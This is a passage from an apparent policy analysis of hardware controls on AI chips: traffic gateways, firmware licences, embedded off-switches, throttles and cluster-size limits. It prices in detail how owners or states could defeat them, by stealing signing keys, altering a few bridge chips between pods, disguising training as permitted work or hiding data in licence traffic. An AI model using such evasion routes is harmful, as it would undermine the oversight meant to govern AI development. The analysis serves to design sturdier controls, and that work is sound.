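A regulator can also look for the results of hidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of all data that passes through. This short digital fingerprint changes if the data is altered, so the regulator can keep a record without reading the contents. Later, an auditor can pick some fingerprints and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

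The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic where an owner could hide messages, and evens out timing variations that could carry a code. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can check what the other's equipment sends. The design should fit existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

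A gateway would make a secretly trained model harder to use, though it would not stop the owner from training it. Without a gateway, the owner could send a one-terabyte model out over a typical 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. With one, sending the model out or serving it to customers would create traffic that no declared job explains. If the $300 million model were worthless inside the building, the owner would have given up $139 million of permitted work and gained nothing. Someone could still carry the model out on a portable drive, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that the building is under physical monitoring.

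## What is gained by defeating workload licensing

Defeating a licence can take a chip from doing almost nothing to running at full speed, whereas defeating a meter does not make the chip any faster. The gain from defeating a licence can therefore approach the whole value of the chip's computing, depending on what the licence permits. An allowance licence permits any kind of work up to a set amount. An approved-work licence permits only certain jobs, such as running a particular model.

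### How an allowance licence works

O'Gara and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 working paper by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, which divides a licensing system into licences, meters and throttling actions. The licence states how much work the chip may do, the meter counts the work, and the throttling action slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update:

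1. The regulator writes a small file with the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, and signs it with a private key.
2. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks that the ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records its number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
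4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The chip never has to connect to the internet, because its owner could request licences by email and load them by hand. The scheme is known in the literature as "offline licensing".

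A regulator can shut a chip down by not renewing its licence. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a shutdown command. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" because governments could use it to halt large training runs on chips already exported.

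Owners could delay such a pause by saving up licences. With three months of unused licences for all 10,000 chips, the owner in the running example could do another $44 million worth of work after renewals stopped. Petrie suggests that regulators could require an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

The main attraction of the firmware design is that it could be built quickly. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and public documents suggest that the H100 already has the security features the design needs. It is less clear whether the H100 has enough secure memory to record which licences have been used. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits that nobody can reset. If each licence used up one of 100 bits, a chip with a five-year working life would need licences that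 last 18 days each. A thief who stole a freshly licensed chip could then get up to $880 worth of work out of it before it stopped.

Intel On Demand, Intel's commercial licensing scheme, let customers unlock chip features for a one-time fee or on a metered plan, as TweakTown reported when the scheme launched. According to TechSpot, the features included an accelerator for data analytics and Software Guard Extensions, Intel's trusted execution environment. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel is discontinuing the scheme, whose public code it archived in November 2025.

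An owner who breaks an allowance licence gains the use of the whole chip. Breaking the lock on an Intel processor would have given a customer only a few extra features, because the processor still did its ordinary work without a licence.

### What the lock is worth

Suppose that without a licence, the chips in the running example fall to 1 per cent of their normal speed. They would do less than $2 million worth of work a year, so a break would restore

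0.99 × $175 million = about $173 million

or about $17,300 per chip. An openly adversarial owner with a ready-made method would pay up to that much to alter each chip for a year's use. Over three years, the same chip would be worth $52,000 to unlock, although an owner who could buy unrestricted chips for $30,000 would hardly pay more than that.

The 1 per cent is an assumption, and it might not be possible to slow a chip that far without stopping it altogether. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated a range of hardware throttles on a model of NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They tested the throttles on inference, in which the chip first processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. Shrinking the chip's main cache (a store for data it will soon need again) to an eighth of its size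 slowed prompt processing by up to 80 per cent but hardly affected token generation. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of token generation by 80 per cent but hardly affected prompt processing.

The deepest reported cut from any single throttle is 87 per cent. Some combinations of throttles had a larger effect than expected from their separate results, so a deeper cut may be possible. The next table shows how the depth of the cut affects the owner with 10,000 chips.

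| Chip's speed without a licence | Work still possible each year | Gain from a break | Minimum cost per chip that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | $175 million | $17,500 |
| 1 per cent | $1.8 million | $173 million | $17,300 |
| 20 per cent | $35 million | $140 million | $14,000 |

A weaker throttle that leaves chips at 20 per cent of their speed reduces the required protection by only about a fifth, yet it gives an unlicensed owner of 10,000 chips the equivalent of 2,000 unrestricted ones without any attack. A state with plenty of money and electricity could make up the lost computing power by acquiring five times as many chips.

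Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the throttling circuits. Their simulations therefore provide evidence about how much a lock could slow a chip, but not about how much it would cost to break the lock.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's firmware design has several single points of failure, including the meter and the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie expected physical attacks on them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but a state that perfected one could use it on every chip it owned. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is meant to make each chip much more expensive to alter by spreading the licence check over thousands of security blocks.

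Each block generates its own random number and waits for the authoriser to sign it. A valid signature raises the block's allowance, every operation lowers it, and turning off the power resets it to zero. The block also does a small part of the chip's essential work, such as routing data, so an attacker can't just cut it out. It stops doing this work when the allowance runs out. Photographing the circuits would not reveal a secret, because the block contains only a public key.

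To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. The clandestine project described earlier, with its $1 billion budget, could afford up to $20 per block. But if a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker must disable 5,000 of them, the $17,300 gained from a year's use comes to only about $3.50 per block.

Ruined chips could cost the attacker far more than the edits themselves. Suppose each edit succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins a $30,000 chip. The attacker would complete all 5,000 edits on only about one chip in 150, and would ruin more than $4 million worth of chips for each one it unlocked. Just to recover the cost of the ruined chips from a year's use of the unlocked ones, it would have to fail no more than about once in 11,000 edits.

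This arithmetic holds only if the attacker must defeat the blocks one by one. If all 10,000 are copies of the same circuit, one flaw in its logic could let the attacker defeat them all at once. A program might also avoid the blocks by using only parts of the chip that none of them controls. The paper recommends mixing several independently designed kinds of block and auditing the layout for unguarded paths. These precautions matter at least as much as the number of blocks, since adding more identical ones would not fix a shared flaw.

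Fitting the blocks on the chip is a smaller worry. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The budget of 40,000 does look tight, because the circuit that checks signatures takes about 36,000, which leaves 4,000 for everything else. Storing a 128-bit random number could use more than half of those, at roughly 20 transistors per bit. The block also needs a counter for its allowance, and the paper suggests having spare counters. But even if each block needed twice as many transistors, the blocks would take up only 1 per cent of the chip's total.

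The blocks would also be exposed across the chip, as Ansari noted about using them for metering. Designers would have to fit them into a crowded layout, and a faulty block could stop a customer's legitimate work.

### One key for every chip

An attacker who steals the authoriser's private key can sign valid licences without altering any chips. For the owner in the example, the key would be worth $173 million, the same as altering all 10,000 chips. If a million chips accept licences signed with that key, the key could unlock $17 billion worth of computing a year.

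No safe or guard could make the key cost $17 billion to steal, so the designer has to limit what one theft can achieve. The simplest way is to require several signatures. Petrie suggests that a chip might need licences signed by two-thirds of the approved regulators, so a thief who stole one of three regulators' keys would gain nothing. Stealing two keys from organisations in different countries, with different staff and computers, should be much harder than stealing two from the same building.

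*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using separate keys for each batch of chips, which would reduce the value of one stolen key from $17 billion to $173 million for a batch of 10,000. This works only if the authoriser stores the keys separately, because a thief who broke into a shared vault would get all of them. Separate keys would also add manufacturing costs, because the factory would build the public key into the circuit and each new key would need a new photomask (the stencil that prints part of the chip). Masks for advanced chips are expensive, so a manufacturer would probably want batches much larger than 10,000.

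Building in the public key prevents anyone from swapping it for a false one, but it also prevents the authoriser from replacing it after the private key is stolen. Petrie's firmware design stores the public key in the firmware, where an update could change it, but a hostile owner would presumably refuse to install that update. Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processor block any chip whose owner doesn't update its firmware every few months. With a three-month limit, the thief in the example would gain about $43 million before the stolen key became useless, unless it had also stolen the key for signing updates.

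The authoriser can also store its keys more safely if it uses them less often. Suppose every block needs two licences a day, the rate in one of the off-switch paper's calculations. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to sign 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 every second, so its keys would have to be in constant use on networked computers. The firmware design needs only one licence per chip every few days or weeks, so a regulator could sign them on a machine with no network connection.

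The off-switch paper recommends hardware security modules, which sign messages without releasing the key. A hacker who took over the computers connected to a module might still get it to sign false licences, but only until the authoriser regained control, whereas a hacker with a stolen copy of the key could keep signing them after that.

Firmware licensing depends on the chipmaker's signing key too. Anyone who holds the key can make firmware without the lock look official, and Petrie warns that a dishonest employee could do the same from inside the company. An honest mistake could be nearly as bad, because if the chipmaker signs and releases flawed firmware, owners who haven't yet installed a later version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

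### Licences for approved kinds of work

The owner of a chip with an approved-work licence can still earn money from permitted work, so breaking the licence gains the owner only the difference between what forbidden and permitted work earn. If permitted work earns $1.50 per chip-hour and forbidden work earns $2, altering all 10,000 chips gains the owner $44 million a year. That is a quarter of the gain from breaking an allowance licence, and an attack would have to cost only about $4,400 per chip to deter the owner.

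The difference can be far greater for an attacker with a strategic purpose. A government that valued the forbidden work at $10 an hour would gain $745 million, or about $74,500 per chip. It would probably buy unrestricted chips for $30,000 each if it could, but if export controls prevented this, it would have a strong reason to attack the licence.

Manufacturers have already sold chips that restrict particular kinds of work. NVIDIA made the RTX 5090D, a gaming GPU for the Chinese market, with the same basic specifications as the ordinary RTX 5090. But Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports that its AI performance was 29 per cent lower, by a method the article calls a mystery. If the chips in the running example had the same 29 per cent cut, defeating the restriction would be worth $51 million, or $5,100 per chip.

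Restricting one kind of work is harder than stopping a chip entirely, because something on the chip has to recognise the work. Petrie notes that NVIDIA faced this problem with the cryptocurrency mining limits it introduced in 2021, and that an allowance licence avoids it. As with metering, an owner may be able to disguise forbidden training as permitted inference without altering any device, losing only the time that the disguise wastes.

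In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, described earlier, disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The next table applies those slowdowns to both owners, assuming that the disguise works and that permitted work is worth $1.50 per chip-hour.

| Value of forbidden work per chip-hour | Gain from altering every chip | Gain with a 28 per cent slowdown | Gain with a 69 per cent slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
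| $2 | $44 million | None | None |
| $10 | $745 million | $499 million | $140 million |

The commercial owner would do better to stick to permitted work than to disguise forbidden work, even with the fastest method, but the government would still gain a great deal from the slowest. Restricting the kinds of work a chip can do may therefore keep a cloud company compliant but fail against the attackers who worry regulators most.

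Approving specific jobs would make it harder to disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could digitally sign a particular workload as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. The chip would then only have to check that the job matched the signed one. The off-switch paper also mentions licences for specific model weights but leaves them for future work.

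Even a perfect match wouldn't show what the owner is using the model for. The same approved model could summarise medical records or the private messages of dissidents, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices can't verify who ultimately benefits from a workload. They also describe how an owner might get round a limit on model size by combining several permitted models into a larger system. They expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so a regulator could compensate by setting the limit somewhat lower.

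### When a model leaves governed chips

A licence can restrict how an owner uses a model only while the model stays on chips that enforce the licence. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that a chip should encrypt a powerful model's weights before sending them anywhere, so that only other approved devices can read them. A developer could then let a foreign government run a model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards.

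Aarne and Petrie warn that extracting a powerful model from such a system "may only require compromising one device". If so, to deter an attacker who values the model at $300 million, a single device would have to cost $300 million to compromise, compared with $17,300 per chip for the allowance licence.

Whether one device is enough depends on how the system distributes the weights. DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so the model needs at least nine H100s. An attacker who broke into one H100 would find about a ninth of the model in its memory. But if every approved device may request any part of the model, the attacker could use the compromised one to request the other parts in turn, and the rest of the system would send them. One device would also be enough if it contained many chips, and Petrie and colleagues suggest putting several in a single enclosure.

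A designer could allow each device to decrypt only its own share of the weights. The attacker would then have to compromise at least nine devices, and the minimum cost per device would fall to $33 million. This is a large improvement, but $33 million is still over a thousand times the price of a chip. The claim about a single device is therefore too strong for some designs, but even for those designs, no plausible amount of tamper resistance would be enough on its own.

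Aarne and Petrie's warning also matters because nobody can reverse the theft of a model. Inspectors who discover an unlicensed chip can seize it and end the owner's gain, but by the time they discover a theft, the thief may already have copied the model to other countries. The gain then lasts as long as the model is useful, however quickly the inspectors act.

A stolen model goes out of date, which limits the commercial and military lead it provides. With Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, a thief who stole a frontier model in October 2026 might have gained a lead of little more than half a year. This is less comforting if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because it will remain just as capable of that after better models appear.

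The thief also needs to run the model on chips that don't enforce the licence. At the rate assumed earlier, 100 agents would need 20 chips, which a criminal group could obtain, while 50,000 agents would need 10,000. A licensing system that covered nearly all large clusters would therefore still limit how widely a thief could use the model, although a few copies might be enough for some of the worst uses. An attacker who only wanted a roughly similar model might not break into a device, since they could train an imitation on the original's answers.

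Today's trusted execution environments were not designed to withstand such attackers, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module", which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. The module would leave out general-purpose software and accept only a few kinds of request, such as a prompt for the model to answer. This would give an attacker fewer openings, but one who broke into a module that held the whole model would still get all of it.

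Limiting how much data can leave the building is a useful second barrier, because weights are much larger than most answers. Licensing would weaken this barrier slightly, since the security blocks have to send their random numbers to the authoriser. The off-switch paper puts this at about 10 kilobytes per chip and notes that it may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. If 10,000 chips each sent that much twice a day, an attacker who hid stolen data in the messages would need almost 14 years to smuggle out a terabyte, but could steal a password or a signing key almost immediately.

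Petrie and colleagues also suggest allowing for later improvements to models that legally leave governed chips. Their new owners could train them further or combine them with others, but probably couldn't improve them more than a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would. A regulator that wanted no unrestricted model to exceed the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP could therefore let only models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP leave the chips.

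### The dispute over remote disabling

Bill Foster's planned bill on operating licences for advanced GPUs would bring these questions before Congress in 2027. NVIDIA is likely to oppose any such requirement. It has said that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and it promoted its own tracking tool as having no kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes NVIDIA's statement about backdoors to defend location checks, which the fund says could not alter a chip's performance or stop it from working.

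That defence doesn't extend to licensing, because an authority other than the user decides whether the chip keeps running. The buyer of an RTX 5090D doesn't control its AI limiter either, but the buyer knows about that restriction before paying, and nobody can use it to shut the card down in a crisis.

NVIDIA's objection is strong on security, because a system that can disable a million chips would be an obvious target for sabotage. At $48 a day per chip, stopping them all would cost their owners $48 million a day. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state might hide a backdoor in the mechanism and use it to stop a rival's chips or to introduce subtle errors that hold back the rival's research. An attacker could also permanently disable the chips by destroying the signing keys.

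Licensing by renewal removes one of these dangers, because there is no "off" command for a hacker to send. To disable the chips, the hacker would have to block new licences until the old ones expired. A seven-day licence would give the authoriser up to a week to restore the connection or deliver licences on a storage device. A thief could also use a stolen chip for that week, but that use is worth only $336. Backup copies of the keys would protect against their destruction, but would also give attackers more copies to steal.

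Requiring several signatures involves a similar compromise. If all three authorities have to sign, a thief needs three keys, but a saboteur can stop every chip by disabling one authority. If any two of the three are enough, the thief needs only two keys, but the saboteur has to disable two authorities. Requiring two seems better for chips that hospitals or power companies depend on.

Governments also have reason to be suspicious because whoever issues the licences could use them against rivals. Aarne and Petrie think it probably wouldn't work for one bloc of countries to design the other's guarantee processors, because flaws in the licensing mechanism might let the designing bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. Deciding who has to sign a licence is also a political problem. If one government's signature is enough, no country can shut down a rival's chips, but each can license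 its own forbidden training. Requiring every government to sign gives each one a veto over the others.

Ma and colleagues also object that a complete shutdown stops harmless work on the same chip. They recommend slowing the chip in proportion to the suspected danger, and their throttles took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. Slowing the chip makes sense when someone is investigating a suspicious program in an otherwise legitimate data centre. It is much less suitable for smuggled chips, whose owner would still benefit from running them at a fifth of their speed.

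Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" to protect owners. A chip without a licence could still run in a small cluster or do jobs that the authorities had irrevocably approved, such as running popular models with safeguards. The authorities would have less power over the owner, and the owner would have less to gain from an attack. If the work allowed without a licence were worth $1.20 per chip-hour, defeating the licensing would gain the owner in the example $70 million a year instead of $175 million. To deter the owner, an attack would have to cost at least $7,000 per chip instead of $17,500.

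The baseline would have to be right from the start. Petrie and colleagues point out that nobody could reliably force owners to update it, so an owner who found a loophole could keep exploiting it for the life of the chip. Approving models irrevocably is also risky, because people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release.

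## What is gained by defeating cluster-size limits

An owner who defeats a cluster-size limit can use all the chips for one job, which a large training run needs but most jobs don't. That is the only gain. The owner gets no extra computing, because every chip was already running at full speed.

### Fixed pods and adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a fixed pod, the manufacturer decides in advance which chips may exchange data at full speed. A root of trust checks that nobody has added chips or changed the firmware, and the chips stop working if somebody has.

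Repairs are a problem for a fixed pod. Rahman notes that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 256 chips would have a failure about every eight days. Without replacements, the pod would slowly shrink. If replacements were allowed, somebody would have to authorise each new chip, and an attacker could try to pass off an extra chip as a replacement.

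Under an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic ID. It checks the ID of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and blocks connections beyond a set number. A regulator can change that number with an authorised message, for example to let an approved developer link 100,000 chips while limiting everyone else to 256.

Limiting the number of partners each chip can have does not by itself limit the size of the cluster, since a chip with only eight partners could still belong to a chain of thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips and network switches may detect only the devices directly connected to them. The software that manages a data centre can detect much more, but the owner runs that software and might be able to tamper with it easily.

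One proposed way to enforce a cluster-size limit is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip. A chip outside the authorised group could still receive the data but couldn't read it, so whoever hands out the keys decides how large the cluster can be. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but its direct links to other chips would probably need extra circuits. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add them, because encrypted links also protect customers' models from theft. The encryption has to cover every route out of the chip, or the owner could send data through the main processor instead, though more slowly.

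A guarantee processor could also enforce the limit by handling all traffic to and from the chip. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

The limit can be built into network equipment instead of the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose equipment with a physical switch between a normal speed of 400 gigabits per second and a restricted speed of 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm the switch's position, and a metal cage around each pod would block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop, compared with three to five for a limit built into the chips. But it would be easier to undo, because a country that left the treaty could replace the equipment.

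### Little market value, great strategic value

Suppose a limit divides the 10,000 chips in the running example into pods of 256, which makes about 40 pods. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

- one pod: 10^26 / (256 × 4 × 10^14) = 9.8 × 10^8 seconds, or about 31 years
- all 10,000 chips: about 289 days, as calculated earlier

A model that took 31 years to train would be obsolete long before it was finished, so the limit effectively rules out the run.

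A company that rents out 10,000 chips for small jobs would gain almost nothing by defeating the limit. A customer who needs 20 chips to run a model pays $2 an hour for each, whether or not they can exchange data quickly with the other 9,980, so the company earns about $175 million a year either way. If customers would pay 5 per cent more for chips in one large cluster, the company would gain $8.8 million a year, or $880 per chip. Even that is optimistic, because the company would have to advertise a cluster larger than the rules allow.

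An owner that wants to train a large model has much more to gain. In the metering example, the model is worth $300 million and the chips could have earned $139 million on permitted work, so the gain is again $161 million. A government that valued the model at $1 billion for military reasons would gain $861 million.

A cluster-size limit is meant to stop the few owners that want a frontier model and can't get the computing legally. A regulator who judged by market rents would conclude that the limit needs almost no protection, which would be right for nearly all other owners but not for these few.

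### Linking pods through a few altered chips

An attacker may not have to alter every chip. In data-parallel training, each pod holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the pods average their gradients, the numbers that specify how to correct each weight. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could covertly pass the averaged gradients between pods. The other chips could stay within the limit, because they would exchange data only with chips in their own pod.

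The next table gives the minimum cost per device that would deter each attack, leaving out penalties and development costs.

| What the attacker alters or steals | Number | Company that gains $161 million | Government that gains $861 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 10,000 | $16,100 | $86,100 |
| One chip in each pod | 40 | $4.0 million | $21.5 million |
| Two chips in each pod | 80 | $2.0 million | $10.8 million |
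| The key that authorises a higher cap | 1 | $161 million | $861 million |

If the attacker needs to alter only one bridge in each pod instead of all 10,000 chips, altering each device must cost 250 times as much to make the attack equally expensive. A chipmaker could plausibly make a chip cost $16,100 to alter, but not $4 million. Stealing the key works only if the cap is adjustable. Requiring signatures from several authorities would make the theft harder, as it would for licences.

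However, each bridge has limited bandwidth. Suppose an altered chip can pass on 50 gigabytes (GB) a second, about the speed of one 400-gigabit link. A model with a trillion weights has 2,000 GB of gradients at 16 bits each, so one bridge would take 40 seconds to pass them on. If the chips take 25 seconds to compute each step and then wait for the exchange, the run would take 2.6 times as long as in an unrestricted cluster. Five bridges in each pod would cut the wait to 8 seconds, but the attacker would have to alter 200 chips. A cost of about $800,000 per chip would then be enough to deter the company.

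The attacker would also lose five or six of the 40 bridges during the 289 days if they failed as often as Meta's hardware, and each failure would cut off a whole pod until someone altered another chip. A cautious attacker would want at least one spare bridge in each pod, which would halve the cost per chip needed to deter the attack.

The small number of altered chips makes the attack easier to hide. If inspectors have an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing each altered chip, an attacker with 40 of them has a 67 per cent chance of escaping notice. A company that would lose $300 million in chips if caught would still face an expected penalty of $99 million, which lowers the deterrent cost from $4.0 million per chip to about $1.5 million. The prospect of this penalty would not deter an openly adversarial government.

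Inspectors could look for the traffic instead of the altered chips. Gateways like those Cankaya and colleagues propose would record it if the defender put one on each pod's outside connection. Power use is another clue, because thousands of chips that train together also pause together. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training Llama 3.1 caused sudden power swings of tens of megawatts, although they expect an owner could hide them by slowing training slightly.

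Designers can make the attack harder by enforcing the limit in both the chips and the network equipment. An altered chip would then still have only a slow link to the outside, so the attacker would also have to replace the equipment or run a hidden cable past the cameras. Smaller pods also help. With 64 chips in each, the attacker would have to bridge about 156 pods, and the deterrent cost for the company would fall to about $1 million per chip.

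### Training that rarely needs to communicate

Low-communication training may remove the need for a bridge. The best-known method, DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. Each pod starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each pod trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. The pods exchange the total changes to their weights and average them.
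4. Every pod updates its copy with the average and begins another round.

Exchanging changes less often can save years. A model with 70 billion weights has 140 GB of 16-bit gradients, which take 140 seconds to send over a link that carries 1 GB a second. If the pods sent them after every 10-second step, each step would take 150 seconds and the 289-day run would take almost 12 years. If the pods exchanged changes only every 500 steps, they would wait 140 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of training, which would add about 3 per cent, or eight days, to the run.

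Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training sites sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, each in shortened form. Each site saved what it left out and added it to later updates, so small corrections were delayed rather than lost. For a model with 70 billion weights, this reduces each exchange to about 1.9 GB. The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps.

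The table shows how many times longer training would take than in an unrestricted cluster, for the same model and 10-second steps. It assumes the pods wait during each exchange and a central server does the averaging, and it ignores any loss of quality. The last row hypothetically combines rare exchanges with Covenant-72B's compression.

| How the pods exchange updates | 1 GB per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
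|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 15 times | 1,100 times | 112,000 times |
| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 1.03 times | 3.2 times | 225 times |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 1.01 times | 1.5 times | 52 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed | Almost no change | 1.03 times | 4.1 times |

Linking 40 pods is pointless if the bandwidth limit makes training 40 times slower, because one pod alone would finish just as soon. A limit of 1 megabit per second therefore makes Covenant-72B's method pointless, but not the hypothetical combination. A limit of 1 GB per second hardly slows any of the low-communication methods, though it is only a fiftieth as fast as a 400-gigabit link.

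Scher and Thiergart arrived at a limit of 1 megabit per second by comparing the traffic from training and inference. For Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, they calculated that each pod of 128 chips would send about 131 gigabytes a second in standard training. The text that such a pod reads during inference amounts to 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less. They assumed that low-communication methods could reduce the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second, and chose a limit about 100 times lower. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

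They also considered pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. A 1-megabit link would carry the results for about 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression raised this to 1,250, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

Such a strict limit would inconvenience honest owners. Loading Llama 3.1 onto a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly restoring full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An attacker could exchange updates between pods during these periods, but the pods would have to train separately for more than 17,000 ten-second steps in between, which would probably ruin the model.

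*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) shows that exchanging updates too rarely can make a model worse. Eight groups of chips trained a model with 1.5 billion weights over slow links. When they exchanged updates every 100 steps, the model reached a perplexity of 18.65, and at the slower of two link speeds the groups spent 36 per cent of their time computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised that share to 85 per cent but worsened the perplexity to 28.17.

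Larger models seem to suffer less. Rahman estimates that training a model with 250 billion weights wastes about 9 per cent of the computing if the groups exchange updates every 50 steps, and his formula gives about 13 per cent for every 500 steps. Averaging many copies that have learned from different data causes a bigger loss. In the runs he modelled, it left 15 to 90 per cent of the computing effective.

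These losses determine how much an owner would still gain from tampering. If low-communication training needed 20 per cent more computing, the owner in the example could leave its chips unaltered and use an extra $28 million worth of chip time. Altering 40 chips would then save it at most $28 million, or $700,000 per chip, instead of the $4.0 million per chip calculated earlier. If low-communication training needed twice as much computing, tampering would save $139 million, or about $3.5 million per chip. Better training methods therefore make tampering less attractive, but only because they make the limit less effective, and an owner that relied on them would have no altered chips for inspectors to find.

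### How large the runs have become

The largest known training run over the public internet, which Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026, produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Lidin and colleagues assumed links of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The chips computed for 20 minutes at a time and then waited an average of 70 seconds, so they were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time.

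The model's test results matter more than the time spent computing, which doesn't show whether the computing was useful. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in an ordinary data centre on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 84.3 per cent to Covenant-72B's 80.6. The two models used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. It does show that slow links need not ruin a model of this size, although Llama 2, from 2023, is an old point of comparison.

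*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model with 107 billion weights over a 1-gigabit network, with a 357-fold increase in training speed and negligible loss of quality. The comparison must be with standard training over similarly slow links, since a slow network could not make training hundreds of times faster than on a cluster with fast links.

| Training run | Weights | Links between groups | Reported efficiency or quality |
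|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Internet | Chips busy about 82 per cent of the time |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Internet | 24.2 per cent on MMLU |
| *DiLoCoX*, 2025 | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second | Negligible loss of quality |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Chips busy 94.5 per cent of the time |

Consilience's MMLU score is about the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four possible answers. Consilience was trained on slightly more tokens than Covenant-72B, using a different method, so model size and the amount of training data alone don't guarantee a useful model.

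Google's more recent work focuses on reliability. Its method lets groups of chips carry on when others fail, and can mix different kinds of chips in one run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also compares the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time while training a model with 5 billion weights in two data centres. With one-second steps, standard training needs 183 gigabits per second and the new method with compressed updates needs 0.75, about 240 times less.

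### Whether the methods can reach the frontier

All of these runs are far smaller than frontier training. Rahman estimates that Covenant-72B, the largest internet run so far, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A single 256-chip pod in the running example could perform that much computation in 54 days without communicating with any other pod. Covenant-72B is therefore no evidence that 40 such pods could together train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

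Rahman's estimates for larger runs come from a simulation based on experiments that used at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. He extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more copies. He is confident that low-communication training can exceed the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

His results also suggest that the methods become very inefficient at that scale when small groups of chips are linked by ordinary internet connections. The hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $31 million, while the hardware for 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion, over 120 times as much for ten times the compute. The model from the larger run would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. Pods of 256 chips should do better, since each pod has more memory and there would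 be fewer copies of the model to average.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that decentralised training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute has grown about fivefold. If both trends continued from Covenant-72B in March 2026, with Grok 4 as the frontier, decentralised runs would catch up in about five years. This is less reassuring about an owner who already has 10,000 chips in one building than about volunteers who have to find theirs.

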